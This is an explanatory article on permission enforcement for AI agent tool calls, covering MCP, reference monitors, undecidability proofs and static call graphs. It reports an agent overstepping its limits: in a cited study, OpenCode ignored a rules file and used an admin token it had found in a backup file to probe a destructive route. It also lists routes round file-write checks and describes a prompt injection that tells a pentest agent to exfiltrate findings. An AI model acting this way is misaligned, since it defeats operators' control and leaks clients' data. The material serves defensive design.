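# Enforcing permissions on AI agent tool calls when call sites are dynamic or opaque

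## Tool calls, call sites and the requirement to check every action

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. Companies use agents to edit code, query databases, answer mail and administer servers. The people who deploy an agent usually want to allow some actions, require a person's approval for others, and block a few. The software that enforces these rules is the agent's permission system.

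Operating systems have had permission systems for human users and their programs for decades, and much of the theory also applies to AI agents. The new difficulty is finding the actions to check. An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests from the model that name a tool and supply its arguments, and no part of the agent's program lists in advance which calls the model will make. The tools themselves may appear halfway through a run, may be general enough to do almost anything, or may run on somebody else's machine. Any action the permission system misses could cause harm by accident or be exploited by an attacker who looks for it. The practical question is whether the system can check every action before it runs, and how anyone could verify that it does.

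### One turn of the loop

Take an agent that maintains a software repository, and a user who asks it to update an outdated library. Before the model produces anything, the surrounding program puts a list of tools into its input, each with a name, a description in prose and a schema of the arguments it accepts. The model's reply then contains a small structured object:

```json
{"name": "write_file",
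 "arguments": {"path": "src/requirements.txt", "content": "..."}}
```

At this point the model has only produced text, and the file is unchanged. The dispatcher, the component that receives the call, looks up the tool's name in a table of available tools and runs whatever function it finds there with the call's arguments. That function writes the file and returns a short result. The dispatcher then appends the result to the model's input, and the next turn begins.

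Only one step in this sequence has an effect, meaning a change or disclosure outside the agent, such as writing a file, starting a process or sending a network request. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) bases enforcement on realised effects because the model's intent is hidden and may be anything.

Stripped of error handling, the dispatcher comes down to one line:

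```python
result = tools[call.name](**call.arguments)
```

A call site is the place where a program invokes a function. In a conventional program, an auditor can search the source and find `delete_user(...)` written out wherever the program deletes a user. In the agent's program, the auditor finds the line above, which handles every tool call. That line is a dynamic call site, meaning its target becomes known only while the program runs. A language model's output selects the target, so the auditor can tell from the source only that some tool may run with some arguments.

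A check on the single line covers every tool call the model emits, so that line is the obvious first place to put one. However, the tool's name and arguments may provide limited information for the check.

The model's output depends on everything it has read, including the results of earlier calls. This makes prompt injection possible, where text the agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. David and colleagues give the example of an agent that a security firm uses to test a client's website. One page contains a hidden comment telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send every vulnerability it has found to an outside address. If the model complies, the resulting tool call is well formed and names a legitimate tool, and nothing in it shows whose instructions the model followed. Anyone who can write a README, bug report or web page that the agent will read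 can therefore influence the value of `call.name`.

### Four cases in which the call site reveals little

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The tools live in separate server programs, and the agent's host program acts as their client. Under the current specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), the client sends a `tools/list` request and the server returns names, descriptions and argument schemas. When the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the name and arguments, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. The specification recommends but does not require that a person be able to deny calls. Engineers at Microsoft, in a post current as of April 2026, point out that the protocol has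 no built-in step that checks a policy to determine whether a particular agent may call a particular tool with particular arguments at that moment.

MCP also makes it easy to add tools during a run. The Model Context Protocol's developer documentation, *Subscriptions*, states, "A server's catalog is not fixed." A server may register a new tool at any time and notify clients that subscribed to changes, which then fetch the list again. The `tools` table can therefore hold a function that did not exist when the operator wrote the permission rules. A tool's name does not reliably identify it, because names are supposed to be unique only within one server. Two servers may each offer a `search`, and the name a server reports for itself may not be unique either. A server can attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves, but under the specification, clients are to treat these as untrusted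 unless they trust the server.

General tools pose a different problem. The standard example is a shell, which executes whatever command line it receives as its argument. The tool's name is the same whether the command runs a test suite or wipes a disk, and the argument is itself a program. In a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the protocol's maintainers judged that an agent with unrestrained shell access "sits one injected instruction away from exfiltration", whether the shell came through MCP or with the host. They added that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, which makes the risk a property of the session rather than of any one server.

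An agent can also write code that calls tools itself. To change two hundred files, a model can emit two hundred tool calls, or it can write a short program with a loop and ask the host to run it. That program contains new call sites that no auditor has seen. The dispatcher can check all two hundred writes if `write_file` inside the program sends each request back to it. If the program instead imports the library behind the file tool, the dispatcher handles only the call to the code runner.

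Finally, a tool is opaque if the permission system cannot observe its internal actions, as with a remote server or a compiled program. The system can observe only the request and the reply. Its only information about what the tool reads, writes or contacts in between is a description written by the tool's author, and nothing ensures that the description matches the code.

These cases often overlap. A server that connects mid-session is usually both new and opaque, and a shell can start any compiled program on the machine.

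### One forbidden change, five routes

The running example is the repository agent, which has a file tool, `write_file`, and a shell, `run_shell`. Halfway through the session, the user connects an MCP server for project housekeeping, which offers `set_option` and `tidy_repo`. The operator's rule is that the agent may edit anything under `src/` but must not change `ci/deploy.yml`, because that file determines which commands the release machine runs. The same forbidden change to that file can happen in at least five ways.

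| Route | Tool call | What a check on the tool's name sees |
|---|---|---|
| File tool | `write_file` with the path `ci/deploy.yml` | `write_file`, as for every permitted edit under `src/` |
| Tool registered mid-session | `set_option` with the key `deploy.command` | A name that the rules do not mention |
| Shell | `run_shell` with `sed -i … ci/deploy.yml` | `run_shell`, as for running the tests |
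| Code written by the agent | `run_shell` with `python fix.py`, a script that uses the file tool's library | `run_shell`, and no `write_file` at all |
| Opaque tool | `tidy_repo` with no arguments | `tidy_repo`, a name that sounds harmless |

A check that also reads the arguments catches more, but not everything. It handles the `write_file` case because the path is an argument. It catches the `sed` command above if it searches the command for the file's path, but it misses `cd ci && sed -i … dep*.yml`, which changes the same file. With `python fix.py`, the path is in a script that the agent may have written several turns earlier, and `tidy_repo` has no arguments to read. The housekeeping server might also hold its own credential for the site that hosts the repository and push the change from there, so the operator's machine would never write the file.

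### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The idea of a check that no program can bypass predates AI agents. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) considered people with different clearances who share one computer and can each write and run arbitrary programs on it. Keeping outsiders out does not stop a malicious user who has a legitimate account, so the defence has to be in whatever controls the execution of programs. Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do. He set three requirements for the mechanism that implements it.

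1. It must be tamper proof.
2. The system must always invoke it.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure.

The second requirement has a consequence that applies directly to agents. Anderson reasoned that if the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs are part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. His example was the HIS 635, a Honeywell machine of the time, with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user program to its own area of memory. But a program had to go through the operating system to read or write a device, and the operating system did most of its work on the program's behalf with that confinement switched off. Even if the operating system were considered the monitor, it ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify.

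A dispatcher that approves `run_shell` but doesn't check what the shell then does repeats this design. By Anderson's reasoning, the shell, the compiler, the scripts in the repository and every program they start become the trusted part of the system along with the dispatcher, which no one intended and no one can verify. He thought a system restricted to answering database queries could avoid this problem and be secure on the hardware of his time, provided that its designers were trustworthy, it checked every reference to the data, and users could not use its facilities for general programming. An agent with three narrow tools resembles that query system, but an agent that also has a shell does not, because a shell allows general programming.

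In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder made the second requirement a design principle called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. It also treats any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier check as suspect, because the authority may have changed since. An "always allow this tool" button is such a scheme, and with MCP the tool behind the name may have changed too. Under a related principle, fail-safe defaults, access should depend on explicit permission, so that anything the designers overlooked stays blocked. In the running example, nobody had heard of `set_option`, so a list of permitted tools blocks it, while a list of forbidden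 tools lets it through.

For agents, completeness can then have an exact meaning. Let $E$ be the set of effects that actually occur in a run, $D$ the set of decisions the monitor makes in that run, and $t$ the time at which a decision or effect happens. The permission system is complete if in every possible run

$$\forall e \in E\;\; \exists d \in D:\quad d \text{ permits } e \;\text{ and }\; t(d) < t(e).$$

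The formula applies to effects, so checking every tool call does not satisfy it. Suppose the monitor permits `run_shell` with the command `make test`, and the repository's build file has a line that rewrites `ci/deploy.yml`. The monitor has decided on the call but not on the write. If permission to run the command includes permission for whatever the command does, the monitor has approved effects it cannot list, since no general procedure can determine beforehand what an arbitrary program will do. A log entry made after the write does not meet the definition either, though it may help investigators.

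David and colleagues split the same requirement into obligations that an engineer can test separately. Event-mapping completeness requires each effect of the relevant kinds to correspond to a correct event in the monitor's vocabulary. Mediation coverage requires each such event to reach the monitor before execution, with no way to execute it after a denial. In the `make test` run, the dispatcher fails event-mapping completeness because its vocabulary has an event for the command but none for the write.

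### Why an instruction to the model is not a check

Operators often state their rules in prose, either in the model's standing instructions or in a rules file at the root of the repository that coding agents read when they start. A one-line rule such as "Never modify `ci/deploy.yml`" changes how likely the model is to emit a given call. It has no effect on a call the model has already emitted, because no component between the dispatcher and the disk checks the call against it. Under the definition, the rule therefore adds no member to $D$.

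Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared rules files with an enforced gate. Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) worked in small repositories, each of which tempted them to do something they shouldn't. In one group of repositories, a service refused the request, but a forbidden older route would have worked. The second group offered a destructive administrator route, the third contained a planted instruction to send an access token away, and the fourth recommended an invented software package. Some runs had a rules file of about 300 words, which included a rule against the specific action being tested. In the first three groups, the runs with this file and the runs with no rules file went through a gate, which was a filter in front of a mock service that used a fixed list of forbidden requests and no model. Dhuri switched off the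 vendors' permission prompts throughout.

In one of these runs, OpenCode had the rules file and still sent seven requests to the destructive route, trying POST, GET, PUT and DELETE in turn. One request carried an administrator's token that the agent had found in a backup file, although the rules prohibited using any credential it had not been given for the task. The gate blocked all seven requests. In its closing message, the agent correctly cited the rule that a second person must confirm any destructive call.

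Attempts of this kind were rare. OpenCode made all of them, in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate (3 without the rules file and 2 with it), and none succeeded. These are too few to tell whether the file lowers the rate. The comparison is further limited because, owing to an error in the run script, Dhuri never ran the agents without the gate at the three web boundaries, either with or without the rules file. There is some evidence that the file influences behaviour. In the five repositories with the destructive route, OpenCode used an access token it had found in every run without the file. With the file, no such token reached the service, though the gate had to stop one attempt. The study is a single-author preprint with 15 runs per condition at each boundary, so it is not a reliable source for failure rates. But one run is enough to show that an agent can send forbidden requests despite an instruction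 not to, and that a separate component can stop them.

Microsoft's engineers report a larger figure from an internal test with 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial. With safety instructions in the prompt as the only defence, they found a policy violation rate of 26.67 percent. Microsoft published the figure to introduce its own enforcement toolkit, and it applies to little beyond those prompts, but it is consistent with the earlier result.

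### Coverage and correct decisions

A permission system can fail because an action never reaches the monitor, which is a failure of coverage, or because the monitor makes the wrong decision about an action that does reach it. A monitor that permits everything protects nothing, even if its coverage is perfect. If a monitor has excellent rules for `write_file` but doesn't check what the shell does, it can decide correctly on every call it receives while an agent changes `ci/deploy.yml` through the shell.

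Dhuri's experiment shows both limits. The gate covered web requests to the mock service but not changes to the repository, so it could not stop Codex CLI from adding the invented package to its project in a run where a neutral file replaced the rules. The gate also judged requests by method and path without reading their contents, so it would have let through a permitted request with a secret in its body. It decided well on the forbidden routes because Dhuri could list them all in advance, which Dhuri concedes is not possible for many real boundaries.

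Prompt injection can cause harm even when the monitor checks every action. A hijacked agent can write a back door into `src/` if the operator has allowed every edit there. The monitor has then applied the policy correctly, but the policy allowed the harm. David and colleagues therefore exclude policy errors from their guarantee, which covers only effects that the monitor mediates.

The remedies also differ, and one can undermine the other. To fix coverage, an engineer moves the check closer to the effect, for instance from the dispatcher down to the operating system, where it applies to every file write on the machine, whichever program makes it. But a check at that level has less information about what the action means. David and colleagues note that a hook in the operating system's kernel can identify the address a program contacts, but if the connection is encrypted, the hook alone cannot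 determine whether the request reads a web page or submits a form. A policy that permits reading and forbids submitting therefore needs a check further up, in the tool or in a proxy that handles the request before encryption, where actions might again bypass it.

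## Why a tool's behaviour cannot be fully certified before it runs

No analyser (a program that reads other programs) can correctly decide, for every tool written in a general-purpose language, whether the tool will ever write to a given file. This holds even when the operator has the full source code, as when the author of the housekeeping server hands over the code for `tidy_repo`. With such an analyser, an operator could inspect each tool once, before the agent may use it, instead of placing checks at several layers. If the analysis showed that `tidy_repo` never writes to `ci/deploy.yml`, whatever its input, the operator would not need to monitor the tool for such writes while it ran.

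### From the halting problem to a forbidden write

David and colleagues prove this for a narrow version of the question. Let $\text{events}(T,x)$ be the stream of effects that a tool $T$ attempts on input $x$, which may go on forever. A tool is free of forbidden effects if no input ever leads it to attempt one:

$$\text{ForbidFree}(T) \iff \neg\,\exists x\;\exists e \in \text{events}(T,x):\; e \text{ is forbidden}.$$

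A tool that passes this test could still do harm, for instance by exceeding a budget or acting on a target outside the permitted scope. Certifying everything an operator cares about is at least as hard.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a function `halts(p, x)` always returned the right answer. A programmer could then write `contrary(p)`, which calls `halts(p, p)`, loops forever if the answer is yes, and stops if the answer is no. When `contrary` receives its own text as input, it therefore loops forever if `halts` returns yes and stops if `halts` returns no. Either answer is wrong, so `halts` cannot exist.

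To carry this over to tools, take any program `M` and any input `w`, and put them into a template:

```python
def tidy_repo(request):
    simulate(M, w)                  # in memory only, no outside effect
    write("ci/deploy.yml", "...")   # runs only if M stops on w
```

The tool ignores its request, simulates `M` on `w`, and attempts the forbidden write if `M` halts. If `M` never halts, the simulation runs forever and the tool accesses no resources. The proof by contradiction has four steps.

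1. Suppose an analyser always finishes and always decides correctly whether a tool is free of forbidden effects.
2. For any `M` and `w`, a short script can fill in the template. The script doesn't have to run the resulting tool.
3. The analyser reads the tool. If it reports that the tool is free of forbidden effects, `M` never stops on `w`. If it reports the opposite, `M` stops.
4. The script and the analyser together therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

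The argument requires a tool language that can simulate arbitrary programs, as Python, JavaScript and shell scripts can, and a policy that forbids at least one effect. David and colleagues used Lean, a system that verifies mathematical proofs by machine, to check only the general step that the tool question is undecidable whenever some undecidable question translates into it. They give the translation from the halting problem in prose, without a machine-checked proof.

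The proof still works if the last line of the template makes a network request or deletes a database instead of writing to a file. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, generalises the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. All such properties are undecidable. Properties of a program's text can be decidable. For example, any text editor can determine whether a script contains the string `deploy.yml`, but that doesn't settle whether the script changes the file.

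*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to a guardrail that sits between the model and the computer and decides which programs may run. In the paper, a program is dangerous if it computes the same function as some known dangerous program. No guardrail can block all of these programs and nothing else. A finite blacklist cannot even block all of them, because anyone can produce endless variants that behave identically, for example by adding code that never runs.

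If a tool violates a prohibition on some write, an operator can confirm this by running the tool until the write happens, but a thousand steps without a violation do not prove that the next step will be safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, explains this using a program that never does anything visible. Any rule about visible behaviour that permits some programs and forbids others must either permit or forbid this silent program, and no procedure can confirm every program in the class it falls into. A prohibition permits the silent program, so no procedure can certify every safe tool. Other rules are harder to check. If the rule is that a program's output must not depend on a secret, no procedure can confirm all the compliant programs, and none can confirm all the leaking ones.

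### A safe tool that a sound analyser must reject

An analyser is sound if it never misses a forbidden effect, and complete if it never rejects a tool that has no forbidden effects. Either property is trivial to get alone, because an analyser can be sound by rejecting every tool or complete by accepting every tool. The halting argument rules out an analyser that always finishes and is both sound and complete for all tools written in a general-purpose language.

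So every sound analyser that always finishes rejects some harmless tool, and Pérez-Acle gives a recipe for building one. In the running example it looks like this:

```python
def tidy_repo(request):
    if analyser_approves(MY_SOURCE):
        write("ci/deploy.yml", "...")
```

`MY_SOURCE` is the tool's own text, which Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees a program can always obtain. If the analyser approved this tool, the tool would write to the forbidden file, and the analyser would have missed a forbidden effect. A sound analyser must therefore reject it. But then the condition is false on every run, so the tool never writes to the file and is harmless.

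A developer could add an exception for this one tool, but the amended analyser is a different program, and the same method produces a new harmless tool that it rejects. Pérez-Acle proves the result for a broader class of checkers, including those that search for a proof of safety and may never finish, and shows that the harmless program a checker fails to certify need be at most a constant amount longer than the checker.

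His other example does not use self-reference. A program of a few lines, which any programmer can read, checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted, so certifying the program would settle the conjecture. No counterexample exists below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so the forbidden action will not occur in any practical test run.

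### The same limit in the permission rules

Undecidability can arise even when nobody analyses program code. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) modelled only the rules by which users and processes pass rights to each other. Their model is a table, the access matrix, with a row for each subject (typically a process) and a column for each object (typically a file). Each cell holds the subject's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. For example, a command might let a process that owns a file enter `read` into another process's cell for that file. The commands contain no loops or branches. They test whether certain rights are present, then add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects.

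The safety question is whether some sequence of commands, run from a given starting table, can put a particular right into a cell that lacked it. Harrison and colleagues showed that no algorithm answers this for every system, because the table can simulate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject stands for one tape cell and owns the subject for the next cell, which records their order. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol in its tape cell and, if the machine is currently reading that cell, the machine's internal state. Each kind of move the machine can make has a corresponding command. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table if and only if the machine reaches that state.

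Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the paper. One was in a proof about a restricted class of systems, and they repaired that proof. The other was in a translation between two versions of the safety question. The main result stands, and they extended it to several other definitions of safety. According to the lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* from Purdue University, the safety question remains undecidable in the monotonic case, where no command removes anything.

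A host's rules may let an agent start sub-agents, connect servers and pass its access on to them. Before approving a grant, an operator may want to know whether it could, some steps later, give the housekeeping server write access to `ci/deploy.yml`. The difficulty of this safety question depends on the rules the host's designer chose. Harrison and colleagues found it decidable if each command performs only a single operation, though they considered such systems too limited to be realistic. It is also decidable if no command can create new subjects or objects, but the worst cases probably take exponential time. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in the same year in which the question can be answered in time proportional to the system's size.

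### What an operator can still establish beforehand

Harrison and colleagues wrote that their theorem should not discourage people who verify operating systems, since it means only that they must work on individual or restricted cases. They compared it with a known fact about the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether some text has two readings, but it is possible to write a particular grammar and prove that it has no such ambiguity. Similarly, an expert may prove that one particular `tidy_repo` is harmless, even though the theorem rules out a single method that works on every tool.

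The main option for automatic checking is to accept false alarms. A sound over-approximation computes a set of effects that includes everything the tool could do, and usually some things it could not. If that set contains nothing forbidden, the tool can do nothing forbidden. Suppose `tidy_repo` writes to a path built from `src/` and a name it looks up in a table. An analyser that doesn't track the table's contents has to assume the name could be anything, including `../ci/deploy.yml`, and reject the tool. If every name in the table is harmless, this is a false alarm. The author can remove it by writing the paths out in full, or the operator can admit the tool and check its writes at runtime.

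*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) applies the approach to agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code. A skill declares what it needs to access, and an analyser called Skillfortify computes an over-approximation of what it might access. According to the paper's soundness theorem, if the analyser reports no violation, no run of the skill exceeds the declaration. However, this guarantee depends on a catalogue of modelled behaviours that the paper concedes is necessarily partial. Skills that assemble a web address or shell command at runtime may need dynamic analysis, which observes actual runs. A strictly sound analyser would have to reject any such skill whose address or command it could not determine in advance.

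Restricting the language that tools are written in removes the problem. If a tool can only be a fixed list of file operations with literal paths, the analyser only has to read the paths, and it produces no false alarms or misses. However, many useful tools can't be written in such a language.

The question becomes decidable if the host stops every tool after $T$ steps, because an analyser can run the tool in a sandbox for $T$ steps and watch. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can do much better in the worst case. A tool can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict that arrives well within the limit is wrong. If reading the code is faster than running it for every tool, the checker must sometimes abstain or err. A sandboxed run also covers only one input, whereas David and colleagues' definition covers all of them.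 For a tool that takes a string, that could mean a run for every string the tool can read within $T$ steps.

Real computers also have finite memory, which makes every question about them decidable in principle. But a machine with $m$ bits of memory has $2^m$ states, and the worst-case amount of computation needed for an always-correct check grows at the same rate. Franco and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion for agents with bounded context, values and running time. They also describe a weakness in certificates that depend on a time limit. If a dangerous program is modified to waste enough steps first, it does nothing harmful within the limit and passes the test. It is harmless on that host, but the dangerous part would run on a host with a longer limit, or on the same host if somebody raised the limit.

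A monitor can still stop the write when the tool attempts it, because the monitor only has to check the attempted write, not predict whether it will ever happen. David and colleagues therefore conclude that tools acquired during a run should run in a sandbox that sends all their effects through the monitor.

### Same code, different instructions

When a language model uses a tool, some of the tool's behaviour can depend on prose instructions, not only on the code discussed so far. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mail skill whose code always calls `send_email(body)` and whose accompanying text tells the model how to write the body. In a benign version, the text prescribes a fixed template. In a malicious version, it tells the model to copy a credential from its context into the message. The code and the interface are identical in both versions, so analysing the code cannot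 show whether the skill leaks the credential.

Li and colleagues turn the example into a theorem about gates. A gate examines a skill or tool description before the agent uses it and decides, for each point where data can leave (here, the email), whether to keep checking it at runtime or to relax the check. Their test for whether relaxing is safe compares pairs of runs that differ only in a secret. Write $O(K,c,s)$ for the probability distribution of what leaves at that point when the agent uses skill $K$ in context $c$ with secret $s$. The point is safe to relax if

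$$\sup_{c}\;\sup_{s_0,\,s_1}\; d\big(O(K,c,s_0),\,O(K,c,s_1)\big) \le \delta,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two distributions and $\delta$ is the tolerance. In words, swapping one secret for another must make almost no difference to the outgoing mail, in any context an attacker can arrange. A gate is sound if this holds at every point for every skill it may receive, given the checks it has kept.

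The theorem has two main conditions. The evidence the gate uses must lead to the same judgment for a safe version and a leaking version of the skill, and the attacker must be able to produce a context in which the leaking version exceeds the tolerance. If both hold, a sound gate that relies only on that evidence must keep the runtime check for both versions. Equal judgments lead to equal decisions, so a gate that relaxed the check for the safe version would also relax it for the leaking version, which would then exceed the tolerance in the attacker's context.

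The theorem depends mainly on the condition about equal judgments, and whether that condition holds depends on the kind of evidence the gate uses. Proofs about the code satisfy it whenever a safe and a leaking version with the same code exist, and so does any analysis of the code together with its interface. A gate that also reads the prose, where the two versions differ, still fails if an attacker can change the text's meaning without changing what the gate extracts from it. Li and colleagues call this a sufficient condition for a blind spot and don't claim that every text reader has one. Their theorem also doesn't rule out a sound model of the agent's full behaviour, if anyone could build one that separates the two versions. It doesn't cover allowlists based on a trusted publisher's identity, which replace analysis with trust in the author.

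They also prove that code evidence is enough if neither the code's output at that point nor the model's choice of inputs depends on the secret. A library call whose arguments are fixed by the code meets both requirements. The mail skill fails the requirement on inputs because the model writes the body from a context that may contain the credential. Certifying the skill would therefore require a guarantee about the model, which work on the code cannot provide.

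This limit differs in kind from the one in Pérez-Acle's halting argument, where the gatekeeper has the complete program and unlimited time, and computation is the only obstacle. The mail skill's computation is trivial, but the text of the email doesn't exist until the model writes it. PACE decides just before the call, when that text, the user's actual request and a record of what the agent has read are all available.

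### Are real tools simple enough to escape these limits?

Pérez-Acle stresses that his theorems concern the worst case and give no probability of harm. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, he found that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This partly supports an engineer who might object that nobody ships a repository tidier that searches for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture. However, random programs are not a sample of the tools people publish, and an attacker doesn't choose tools at random.

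An attacker gains little by hiding a puzzle in a tool's code if the analyser is sound, because it will reject the tool. But it will also reject honest developers' tools that are hard to analyse. If operators tire of these false alarms and switch to an unsound scanner, attackers can try to write malicious tools that it wrongly accepts. No theorem establishes how often existing scanners miss real attacks, so this has to be measured.

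The objection is largely right for narrow tools with fixed arguments and fixed code. It fails for the general tools that make coding agents useful, and even for a tool as simple as the mail skill. Franco and Gershenson consider an agent that may use only approved tools, one of which is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The agent never requests anything outside the list, but it can run any dangerous program by passing it to the interpreter as data, and no algorithm can decide for every input whether it will. A sound analyser would have to reject `run_shell` outright, since some input to it changes `ci/deploy.yml`.

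An operator might replace the shell with a `run_tests` tool that takes no arguments and consists of ten lines of code. The tool executes whatever test files are in the repository, and if those files are under `src/`, the agent has permission to edit them. The agent can therefore change what the tool does without changing the tool's own code.

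## What static analysers of agent programs find and miss

A static analyser can help an operator even if it sometimes makes mistakes. Before deploying an agent, someone has to find out which tools it can reach, which of those can write files or start programs, and where a person has to approve a call. In a large program with several developers, perhaps nobody knows. Static analysers can often answer in seconds. Their mistakes do little harm if a person uses the answers to start an audit, but much more if the operator relies on the answers to decide where to put permission checks.

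### Call graphs and the edges they lose

Many analysers start from a call graph, which has a node for each function in a program and an edge from one function to another if the first may call the second. The analyser begins at the program's entry function, works out which functions each call site in it could invoke, adds an edge to each of them, and repeats the process for those functions. To check whether the program can ever delete a user, it then looks for a path from the entry function to `delete_user`.

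A call graph is sound if it includes every call that could occur in any run. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph*, explain that this is rarely possible, partly because programming languages let a program choose what to call while it is running. Their example uses reflection, a feature through which a Java program can look up classes and methods by name at runtime:

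```java
String className = "Target";
Class<?> cls = Class.forName(className);
Object obj = cls.newInstance();
((Target) obj).hello();
```

A programmer can see that the last line calls `hello` in the class `Target`. OPAL, a widely used call graph builder, misses this call even with its full reflection settings. It can resolve `Class.forName` only if the argument is a literal string. Here the argument is a variable, so OPAL drops the lookup and every call that depends on it. It gives no warning, so a security analyst may conclude that the program never runs `hello`.

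When an analyser can't tell what a call site invokes, it can add an edge in the call graph to every function that might fit. This keeps the graph sound, but in a large program it can make almost everything reachable from almost everything, and the resulting false alarms make the graph useless. The analyser can instead add no edge, which makes the graph more readable but omits real calls.

Python has similar features, and agent programs use them heavily. A dynamic import such as `importlib.import_module(name)` loads a module whose name the program computes at runtime. If the name comes from a folder of plugins, the module may not be in the source code that the analyser reads. A decorator, such as `@function_tool` above a function's definition, passes the function to the agent framework, which stores it for later. The developer's own code never calls that function, so it has no callers in an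 ordinary call graph. The same happens when a settings file lists the tools by name and the framework finds the matching functions at start-up. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which a developer registers a tool in one place and a dispatcher invokes it later, with no direct call between the two.

The dispatcher's line from the running example, `tools[call.name](**call.arguments)`, combines these difficulties. To resolve it, an analyser must find everything that any part of the program puts into `tools`, and then assume that the model could pick any of it. Rafieian and colleagues found a case in which WALA, another Java analyser, failed at the first step. The program stored information about a plugin in a map (a lookup table, like `tools`) and retrieved it later. In the configuration they used, WALA did not model how a map returns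 stored values, so the information never reached the line that used it, and the graph omitted a call on that line.

### Comparing call graphs with real runs

Rafieian and colleagues built CGRizz, a system that finds missing edges and their causes. It runs a program, records the calls that occur, and compares them with the static graph. Any recorded call that the graph lacks is a definite miss. They applied it to OPAL, WALA and a third builder, Soot, with all soundness options turned on. On 25 real-world Java applications, WALA's graphs lacked 223 of the recorded edges, OPAL's 448 and Soot's 548. Including the other benchmark programs, the total was 1,459. These counts exclude calls from inside Java's own libraries and implicit calls by the Java runtime, so the full graphs have more gaps.

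For each missing edge, a language-model agent proposes a cause and the place in the builder's source code where the edge was lost. CGRizz accepts the proposal only if it passes three checks. Code added to the running program has to detect the suspected construct, a small test program has to reproduce the missing edge, and a warning inserted at the suspected place in the builder has to appear when the builder processes that test program. The agents explained 151 edges this way, and a manual audit confirmed every explanation. CGRizz then matched 1,227 more edges to these explanations automatically. This matching is less reliable. In a re-analysis of 100 of these edges, 86 had the cause that CGRizz had assigned. The remaining 81 edges stayed unexplained.

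Soot's maintainers fixed three of the five limitations that the researchers reported to them, but WALA's maintainers described one limitation in their tool as an intentional trade-off that they should document better.

The inserted warnings can stay in the builder, where they flag the same constructs in new programs without anyone having to run those programs. On eight new applications, they covered 5 of 6 causes of missing edges for WALA, 9 of 12 for Soot and 9 of 11 for OPAL. A user who gets a warning learns that the graph is incomplete at that point. But the warnings miss some causes, and the researchers can count only those that their recorded runs revealed. A run may not include every call the program could make, so comparing a graph with recorded runs can reveal missing edges but can't prove that the graph is complete.

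Developers can also change the program to suit the analyser. Rafieian and colleagues gave a coding agent the reports on 47 missing edges and told it to remove the construct responsible for each without changing what the program did. It succeeded for 30 (64 percent), judged by newly generated tests and by whether the edge was still missing. In one application, replacing a reflective field read with a call to an ordinary method, `getCache()`, restored four edges. The 17 failures involved functions that had no safe replacement, or behaviour that no analyser can determine without running the program.

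An agent developer could apply the same remedy by writing the tool list in the source code instead of assembling it from a settings file. That works only for tools the developer knows about in advance, not for those an MCP server registers mid-session. The 64 percent success rate also comes from Java programs, and the rate for Python agents could be quite different.

### How a tool list becomes a possible transfer of control

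AgentFlow, an analyser that Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTFLOW*, present, doesn't try to work out the dispatcher's behaviour from its code. It has hand-written rules for what each agent framework does with the tools a developer declares. The repository agent could be split into two agents, written in the style of the OpenAI Agents SDK, a Python framework:

```python
@function_tool
def read_issue(number: int): ...

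@function_tool
def run_shell(command: str): ...

builder = Agent(name="Builder", tools=[run_shell])
triager = Agent(name="Triager", tools=[read_issue],
                handoffs=[handoff(agent=builder)])
```

The triager agent reads bug reports and can hand the conversation to the builder agent, which has the `run_shell` tool. No line of this program calls `run_shell`, so an ordinary call graph shows no callers for it. AgentFlow processes such a program in four steps.

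1. It recognises the framework's constructs. `@function_tool` defines a tool, and `Agent(...)` defines an agent.
2. It traces each name in a list back to its definition, including names that reach the list through another variable.
3. It records the results as simple facts, such as `BindTool(Builder, run_shell)`, `Call(Builder, run_shell)` and `Transfer(Triager, Builder)`.
4. It turns the facts into edges of a graph.

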